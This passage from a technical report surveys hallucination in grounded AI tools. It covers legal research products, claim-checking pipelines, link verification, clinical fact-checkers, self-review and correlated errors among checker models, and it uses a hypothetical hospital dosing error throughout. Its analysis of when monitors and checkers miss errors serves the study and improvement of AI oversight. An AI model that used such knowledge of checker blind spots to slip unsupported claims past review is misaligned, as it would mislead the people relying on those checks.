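### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

Legal research has a problem similar to the hospital's because legal libraries contain many decisions that later courts have overturned. Vendors in this field once claimed that grounding had nearly solved hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

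Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, including data errors such as repeating an overturned rule, or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. An answer counted as incomplete if it didn't address the question or lacked citations for its factual claims.

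| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. GPT-4, which had no legal library, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so grounding did help.

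Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, which helps explain why so many of its answers were incomplete. Even its complete answers were wrong almost half the time. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement.

The study's first version tested only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the executive's "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, a senior vice president said the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its own articles. The researchers responded in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that Thomson Reuters had repeatedly denied them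 access to the Westlaw tool. The company then provided access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Much of the gap between 90% and 42% could come from the choice of questions. Magesh and colleagues made theirs deliberately difficult and don't claim their rates apply to everyday use. A firm would need to test the tool on its own questions to know which figure is closer to its experience.

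LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. It also said that users can open a "linked" citation, and that a missing link means the system couldn't validate the citation. The company therefore promises only that the cited document exists, not that it supports the statement or is still good law. The hospital agent's "10 mg, per hospital protocol" would meet the same standard.

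### Newer tests of legal tools

These products have changed since 2024, and more recent results are mixed. Afane and colleagues tested the Westlaw and Lexis+ tools that compare laws across all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people start a business while receiving benefits. They graded the answers against a compilation by attorneys at the US Department of Labor.

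| System | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Both commercial tools scored below the best standard RAG system from an earlier study. Westlaw AI found most of the relevant provisions but also reported many that the compilation didn't list, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the relevant provisions. Lawyers would have to discard Westlaw AI's false findings, or search again for what Lexis+ AI missed.

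The comparison is somewhat biased against the commercial tools. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, and Westlaw's 300-character limit forced them to shorten the background for each question. The attorneys' compilation also had gaps. Correcting for these gaps raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but the researchers didn't do the same for Westlaw and Lexis+, so only STARA's original 83% is comparable with their scores. The survey tools also differ from those that Magesh and colleagues tested, so the results don't show whether the vendors' main research products have improved.

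General chatbots have also become stronger competitors to specialised legal tools. For its *VLAIR* report, the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi puts its own accuracy at 80%, against 71% for lawyers working without AI. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent, so the test doesn't update the 2024 figures for Westlaw and Lexis+.

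*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems built for research. Each combined one of two search methods with one of four models and answered questions about European data protection law and a civil code. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

Even a low error rate per claim can affect many answers. With keyword search, GPT-5 hallucinated about 1.5% of its claims on data protection law, but its answers averaged 18 claims. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one, and the actual figure was 20.1%. The search method can also matter. Switching the same model to search by meaning raised the share of answers with a hallucination to 36.2%.

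The lowest figure, 8.3%, is doubtful. For the same system and questions, Das and colleagues report that 16.6% of answers contained a claim that the evidence contradicted. Contradicted claims are supposed to be only one kind of hallucinated claim, so their share can't be higher than the total.

Unchecked AI answers still reach courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most reported cases appear to involve consumer chatbots, but in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

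### Why errors survive grounding

Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and identified likely causes. An answer could have more than one.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned incorrectly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
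| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A retrieved passage can be on the right subject without containing enough to answer the question. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Similarly, a question about dialysis could retrieve the protocol for reduced kidney function. Joren and colleagues found that models often answer from such insufficient context instead of abstaining.

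The model may also follow its training instead of the retrieved text. Magesh and colleagues warn that this can happen when a special rule conflicts with a general one that appeared far more often in the training data. For example, public sources might repeatedly give 10 mg as the starting dose of drug X, while only the hospital's protocol gives 5 mg for patients with reduced kidney function. Asked about such a patient, the model could write "10 mg" and cite the protocol.

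A model can misread a document even when it has the right one. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided, or presented one side's argument as the court's ruling. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes the same problem with Westlaw and Lexis tools, whose answers sounded reasonable but often cited cases that didn't support them. Identifiers and links make such mistakes easier to find but don't prevent them.

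A correct quotation can also come from a document that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching vehicles as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check both whether a source supports the claim and whether it has authority for the relevant place and date.

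Filtering out overturned cases too late can make matters worse. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated rules from overturned cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any cases flagged as overturned. If so, the filter left the false statement in place and removed the user's best clue that it was wrong.

Four of the five designs could fail to catch the hospital agent's error. The superseded protocol is a hospital document, so a restriction to hospital protocols would admit it unless the hospital had marked it as superseded. The selection step could choose its dosing paragraph, the model could quote "10 mg" exactly, and the identifier would open a real page. Looking up the dose in a database of approved doses would give 5 mg if someone had updated the database when the protocol changed.

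## Checking each claim against its source

Grounding controls what a model reads, but the model can still write things its sources don't support. The company Vectara ranks models by how often they add unsupported content when summarising documents. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as of October 2026. Newer models weren't always better, as Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, against 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A claim check looks for these errors after the model has written its draft.

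### The procedure

Most claim checks follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Replace pronouns and relative dates so that each claim makes sense alone.
3. Find the evidence, either in the cited document or in everything the agent retrieved.
4. Test whether that evidence entails the claim.
5. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.
6. Keep supported claims. Repair, remove or refer the rest to a person.

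A claim that isn't found in its source may still be true. Alansari and Luqman call a statement that contradicts its source an intrinsic hallucination and one that adds to it an extrinsic hallucination. They note that the additions are often true.

Suppose the hospital's agent writes this in 2026: "Start patients with reduced kidney function on 10 mg of drug X, per hospital protocol. Last year's trial found it safe for them. Double the dose after a month." The first sentence cites the superseded protocol, the second cites the trial abstract, and the third cites nothing.

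| Claim | Evidence | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting dose of drug X for patients with reduced kidney function is 10 mg | Superseded protocol: start at 10 mg | Supported | Keep |
| The hospital's protocol sets this dose | Same page | Supported | Keep |
| The 2025 trial found 10 mg of drug X safe for patients with reduced kidney function | Trial abstract: all patients had normal kidneys | Contradicted | Repair |
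| Patients should double the dose of drug X after a month | None | Not found | Remove |

The doctor receives this answer: "Start patients with reduced kidney function on 10 mg of drug X, per hospital protocol. A 2025 trial found this dose safe, but only in patients with normal kidneys." The check corrected one sentence and removed another, but the dose is still wrong. The answer may be more convincing than before, because a real document now supports every sentence.

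A check that reads only the cited document can't catch this error. A check that searches everything the agent retrieved could find the current protocol, which gives the dose as 5 mg, but it would still pass the claim if it stopped at the first supporting passage. It also has to look for contradicting passages and flag any claim that some passages support and others contradict.

Splitting text into claims can also introduce errors. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested a system that checks text about a patient against that patient's records. They split the text into sentences and, separately, into smaller claims extracted by a language model. Of the sentences from doctors' own summaries, 19.8% were fragments, instructions or other text that nobody could judge true or false, compared with 0.4% of the extracted claims. But the model sometimes produced nonsense. From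 a sentence that listed several tests and findings, it extracted "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis", which pairs an ultrasound of the heart with an infection around the eye.

A system can show the checker the whole question and answer along with the claim, instead of rewriting the claim's pronouns. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,913 claims in Japanese. All four open models scored lower with the added text, which is a reason to make each claim self-contained.

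The search for evidence matters even more. In VeriFact, the number of facts retrieved from the record affected agreement with clinicians more than any other setting did. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts per claim, the most the hardware could handle. With too few facts, a checker can reject a claim that the record supports.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It misses an error when it accepts an unsupported claim, and it raises a false alarm when it rejects a supported one. The two rates are

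missed-error rate = unsupported claims accepted / all unsupported claims,

false-alarm rate = supported claims rejected / all supported claims.

A single accuracy figure can hide both missed errors and false alarms. If 95 of 100 claims are supported, a checker that accepts everything is 95% accurate but misses every error. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught, which is 50% for this checker. But a checker that misses 33% of errors and wrongly flags 11% of supported claims has the same balanced accuracy as one that misses 11% of errors and wrongly flags 33% of supported claims.

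Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight language models as judges of citations. They took a long report on 25 topics, planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims, and asked each judge whether the source supported the claim. Of the 624 citations, 115 did and 509 did not. The main measure was F1, which for supported citations is

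F1 = 2 × good accepted / (2 × good accepted + bad accepted + good rejected).

The published F1 scores, kappas and label counts together determine the two error rates in the last columns.

| Judge | Cost relative to the cheapest | F1 | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.670 | 2.0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.649 | 2.4% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.726 | 2.6% | 37% |
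| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.750 | 2.9% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.710 | 4.9% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2 | 0.724 | 9.6% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.708 | 10.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 0.671 | 13.9% | 18% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini have almost the same F1, but they make different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 10 bad citations and rejected 52 good ones, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted 71 bad ones and rejected 21 good ones. A hospital checking doses would probably prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro and have a pharmacist review the citations it rejects. For a low-risk internal summary, rejecting that many good citations would make the check a nuisance.

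A judge's price is a poor guide to its performance. The confidence intervals for F1 all overlap, so the test doesn't show that any judge is better overall than the others. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain by up to about nine percentage points, because they rest on only 115 good citations. The test used artificial errors, which may be easier to spot than those a model makes by itself. One was a claim that a Taylor series (a way of approximating a mathematical function) has finitely many terms, cited to a textbook that says it has infinitely many.

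### Four kinds of checker

The table compares the main kinds of checker. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show which kind is best.

| Checker | Takes in | Cost | Missed errors | False alarms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | A claim and a passage | Low | – | – | About 78% balanced accuracy |
| Language-model judge | A claim, a passage and written instructions | Varies about 50-fold | 2–14% | 18–47% | F1 of 0.65–0.75 |
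| Entity comparison | A whole answer and the retrieved passages | About 37 seconds per answer | About 18% | – | AUROC of 80–88% |
| Commercial decision model | A claim, a document and a fixed question | Low | About 33% | About 11% | 77–80% balanced accuracy |

A small entailment model estimates the probability that a passage entails a claim. Developers train it on examples of supported and unsupported claims, many of them synthetic. MiniCheck, one such model released in 2024, matched GPT-4 at this task. The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. Nimble-v4, a 9-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs, scores 77.8% on it. The best single model scores less than two points higher and is three times as large.

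The specialised training seems to matter. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested general-purpose models without it on the same collection. On one set of news summaries, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.5 and the larger 405B version scored 77.7.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given instructions for the task. It costs more to run, but the operator can change the instructions without training anything, and the output can include an explanation of the verdict.

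A commercial groundedness filter is a checker sold as a service. The customer's software sends it a draft and the source text, gets back a score, and blocks or flags drafts that score too low. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed question instead of writing text. These can be used as groundedness filters. Hobbs and Hinson list decision models from Bespoke Labs, Cloudflare, Perplexity, TypeSafe and Liquid AI as the top five on LLM-AggreFact, with scores from 78.5% to 79.5%.

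Hobbs and Hinson also ran two commercial decision models on the full collection. Each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. Their own system combines three models and rejects a claim only when two of them agree that something is wrong. It scored 79.51%, too close to the best single model to tell them apart. Compared with the strictest of the three models alone, it rejected 2.7 percentage points fewer supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that makes the system, although they fixed the test plan in advance and ran the test once.

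Accuracy also depends heavily on the text. The six best models on the leaderboard score 87% to 91% on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries written from supplied text, but only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, where specialists wrote the questions. Random guessing would give 50%. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports 84 for o3-mini on ExpertQA, so the low leaderboard scores may partly reflect how each study labels and scores the claims. A hospital should still test a checker on its own documents before relying on a general score.

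The same six models scored only 64% to 68% on full-length news articles paired with summaries of several sentences. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which breaks each claim into parts, scored 76%. They didn't isolate the effect of the splitting, but the result fits the idea that smaller claims are easier to check.

Entity comparison concentrates on names, dates and quantities, where a small change can make a sentence false. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extract each of these from the answer and find the best matching passage. They then score the match by wording, by meaning and by numbers. The number score is

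shared numbers / all numbers in either text.

If the answer gives a dose of 7.5 mg and the passage gives 5 mg, the score is 0. But if the answer gives 10 mg for patients with reduced kidney function, and the passage reads "5 mg for reduced kidney function, 10 mg for normal", the number score is 1/2 and the wording score is 1 because "10 mg" appears in the passage. An answer can therefore look well supported even when it gives a dose meant for different patients.

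To catch accidental matches, Jia and colleagues score each item again after removing the strongest passage or changing the punctuation, capitals or spacing. A large drop in score suggests the match was superficial. They use the scores to train a language model that marks unsupported items in an answer.

The paper reports the trained models' AUROC, the probability that a checker gives a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random sound one. Across three models, it averaged 80% to 88%. Identifying the individual wrong item was harder, at 77% to 78%. For a newer model, the paper reports a recall of 81.6%, which would mean that the checker missed about 18% of hallucinations. But it also reports a precision of 87.5% and an F1 of 75.4%. These figures are doubtful because an ordinary F1 score can't be lower than both precision and recall. Checking 50 answers took about half an hour,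 roughly a seventh of the time needed by SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares repeated samples.

### Checking that references exist

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. Ordinary software can often check whether the source exists without judging any text.

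*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026) tested links cited by ten commercial models and research agents. The software requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A failed link counted as stale if there was an archived copy and as hallucinated if there wasn't. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of links failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% counted as hallucinated. The table shows five of the ten systems.

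| System | Links | Failed | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Almost all of that gap comes from Gemini, since OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%. In a separate test, results also varied by subject, with 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failing on healthcare questions and 4.0% on mathematics questions.

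The hallucination rates are estimates because the archive is incomplete. A real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated. This error would make the rates too high, although the paper calls them conservative lower bounds. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers then gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which runs the same check while a model is writing. It reports each link as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. The model can replace a bad link and check again. On 435 questions, the share of links that failed changed as follows:

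| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed, 2.4% were classed as dead or probably hallucinated, so the 0.6% may apply only to its final answers. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were bad. Between 10% and 20% of the links from the three larger models stayed "unknown", mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. The researchers opened a sample of 600 of these unknown links in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely blocked.

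For references without links, software can compare titles. Spencer (2026), in *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*, used a language model to sort research abstracts by how well they covered topics such as fatigue and crew morale. Software then compared each title the model cited with the titles the model had received for that topic. It first checked whether one title contained the other, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If not, it accepted a match above 0.85 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

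This check flagged 3.6% of the citations. Some of those may refer to real papers that the search had retrieved for another topic. The similarity rule can also let an invented title through. "Drug X in patients with normal kidney function" and "Drug X in patients with reduced kidney function" have a similarity of about 0.88, so if only the first paper exists, a citation of the second would pass.

Spencer points out that title matching doesn't detect when the model misrepresents the findings of a real paper. To check for this, two people labelled 200 abstracts without seeing the model's labels. Their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.56, but rose to 0.74 after Spencer revised the prompts. The model rarely cited a title outside the set, but its labels for what a paper showed often differed from the reviewers' labels.

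The same gap appears in Leung and colleagues' test, where 98.4% of the links worked and 79.3% led to a page on the right subject, but only 18.4% supported the claim. The planted errors account for much of this low support rate, so it doesn't measure how often citations support their claims in ordinary reports. Still, a link check would have passed nearly all of the bad citations.

### Clinical systems and how well they agree with clinicians

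VeriFact applies the full procedure to patient records. It splits a text into claims, retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's notes, and has Llama 3.1 70B label each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, a generated summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed that they had intubated the patient for a medical procedure, and VeriFact labelled the claim not supported.

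To test it, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the majority view, with further review of disagreements, became the reference label. For summaries written by a language model, the results were:

| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the reference label | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
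| Claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact does better than the average clinician. But the comparison favours VeriFact, because a majority vote removes individual mistakes and is easier to agree with than another clinician. A fairer test would also compare each clinician with a majority vote of the others.

High overall agreement can also come from the easy cases. Most statements in the generated summaries were supported, and the clinicians rarely disagreed about those. Agreement fell to 34% on claims that at least one clinician marked as not supported. Choosing claims this way guarantees some disagreement, but the result still shows that clinicians often differ about which claims are errors. VeriFact also did worse on summaries doctors wrote, which drew on conversations and records outside the notes. Its agreement on claims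 in those summaries was 79.2%, even when the two negative labels counted as one.

SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025, checks medical answers against the web sources they cite rather than against a patient's record. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup showed that an answer can have working links and still not be fully supported, even when the model uses retrieval. For models without search, only 40% to 70% of links were valid.

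More recent medical studies have tested panels of models. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* compared five models with human experts on facts from summaries of cancer research. The panel agreed with the experts most, with a kappa of 0.67, when it accepted a fact only if four of the five models did. The experts agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.43. As with VeriFact, this doesn't prove that the models are better than an individual expert. Larger panels also missed fewer errors.

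Kappa can be misleading when almost every verdict is the same. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, four physicians reviewed an automatic checker's verdicts without seeing each other's ratings. All four agreed in 85% of cases, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.16. Suppose two physicians each mark 95% of verdicts as correct. They would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 92% would give a kappa of (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A study should report both raw agreement and kappa, along with how often the checker missed a real error.

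Some systems judge a whole summary instead of each claim. *Artificial Authority* describes a test in which o3-mini scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its scores agreed closely with clinicians' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect), and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for clinicians. Such a score can help compare systems, but it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, so a doctor still has to look for the error.

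### What a claim check can't detect

A claim check tests whether a claim matches its source, so it misses any error that the claim repeats from the source. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including outdated text that staff have copied from older notes. Adding dates to the notes made no clear difference to its accuracy, so Chung and colleagues suspected that the model took little account of time.

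The hospital could catch its error by making the claim more precise. "Per hospital protocol" implies that the protocol is in force, so the system could rewrite the claim as "The hospital's current protocol sets a starting dose of 10 mg." A passage labelled "superseded" contradicts this claim, but the checker can detect the contradiction only if it receives the label with the text.

Checking each claim against its source also misses omissions, because the check starts from what the answer contains. If the answer correctly gives 5 mg but leaves out the protocol's instruction to recheck kidney function after a week, every claim still passes. To find the omission, a system has to start from the facts the answer ought to contain. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* does this by scoring clinical summaries for the presence of key facts, though someone still has to decide which facts are essential.

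Faulty inference is harder to catch because each premise can be correct. Jia and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the mountain Masherbrum, at 7,821 m, is taller than Khunyang Chhish, at 7,823 m. Both heights match the sources, but the comparison is wrong. Their method flagged the error in this example, where the evidence was two short passages.

Conclusions drawn from several documents are harder to check. Suppose the protocol gives 5 mg for reduced kidney function, and another document notes that many patients over 75 have reduced kidney function. The agent concludes, "Start all patients over 75 on 5 mg." Both premises would pass, but the conclusion doesn't follow because some of these patients have normal kidneys. A checker that compares each claim with one passage at a time would label the conclusion "not found", but it would also reject a valid conclusion that needed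 both documents. A checker that reads the documents together has to judge whether the conclusion follows from them, and Niwa and colleagues found that scores drop when the evidence is spread over several sources. Statements that combine findings were also the least accurate kind in the audit of Kosmos, so claim checks are weakest where agents make many of their mistakes.

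## Cross-checking with other models, databases and fixed rules

The hospital agent's "10 mg, per hospital protocol" can pass a claim check. A cross-check tests the answer in another way, and there are three main designs:

- the model that wrote the answer reviews it;
- a different model reviews the answer, or answers the same question separately;
- ordinary software compares the answer with a database or a fixed rule.

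A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, so the value of each design depends largely on how independent the checker's errors are from the model's.

### When a model reviews its own draft

Self-review is the simplest design, but models often overlook mistakes in their own text. To measure this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in a model's own previous response or in the user's message, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is

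1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own / success rate when it is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. Developers had not trained these models to reason at length, and models with that training may do better.

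Mistakes that models make naturally are harder to catch. Tsui presented models with errors they had made and left uncorrected, but attributed the errors to someone else. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which a different presentation can't fix.

A system can also review a draft in a new session, so that the model doesn't see the conversation that led to it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them.

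| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The full conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| The original request and the draft | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The draft alone | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

Reviewing the draft in a new session, with no other context, worked better than reviewing it a second time in the same conversation. Its lead over a single self-review could be due to chance. Song had originally claimed a clear advantage over a single self-review as well, but narrowed the claim after testing all the runs and excluding one with records of uncertain origin. All four review arrangements missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

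Chain-of-verification is a more structured form of self-review. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it, the model poses its own verification questions before revising. For the hospital, the steps could be:

1. The model drafts "Start at 10 mg, per hospital protocol."
2. It turns the draft into questions, such as "What is the starting dose for reduced kidney function?" and "Which version of the protocol is in force?"
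3. It answers each question without looking at the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and corrects any differences.

If the draft stays in the model's context during the third step, the model may repeat "10 mg". Even without the draft, the method finds the error only if the model generates a question about the version and looks it up in a source that contains the answer.

### Critics, separate answers and votes

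In a critic design, a second model lists problems in the first model's draft, and the first model revises it. The cycle repeats until the critic has no objections or the system reaches a limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses a stricter version, in which the system selects an answer only if the critic accepts it without revision.

A second model can instead answer the question without seeing the draft. Software or a third model then compares the two answers, and if the doses differ, the question goes to a pharmacist. With three or more models, the system can return the majority answer. Semantic entropy also compares several answers, but they usually come from a single model.

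A reviewer that sees the draft can identify the exact sentence that is wrong, but seeing the draft can also bias it toward the draft's answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them. Reviewers also need to see the user's question. If the question mentions a patient's kidney problems, for example, a reviewer that hasn't seen it can't tell that a 10 mg dose is too high. A hospital could therefore give the reviewer the question and the search tools first, and show it the draft only after it has written its own answer.

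### What two checkers miss together

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and the system blocks an answer if either one objects. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. If the misses have a correlation of ρ and each checker misses a share m, both miss

m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

With a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the 4% at zero correlation. The table shows what happens to 100 errors.

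| Correlation | First checker misses | Second checker catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 20 | about 13 | about 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, together they flag 19% when the false alarms are independent and 14.5% when their correlation is 0.5. Requiring both checkers to object before the system blocks an answer would reduce false alarms to 1% and 5.5% respectively, but it would let through every error that either checker missed, which is 36% of errors when the misses are independent and 28% when their correlation is 0.5.

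### How often models make the same mistakes

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.68. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

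Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 for frontier models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong much more often. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. The models in these tests were choosing between responses, so the correlations are only a rough guide to how often two models would both miss a wrong dose.

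*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to claim checking. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation, ρ, into a number of effective votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models. On the main dataset, MNLI, the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models gave about 2.2 effective votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)).

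All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some were ambiguous, but a statistical adjustment for difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

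*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting on multiple-choice legal questions, with similar results to Kohli's.

| Test | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI, another set of sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

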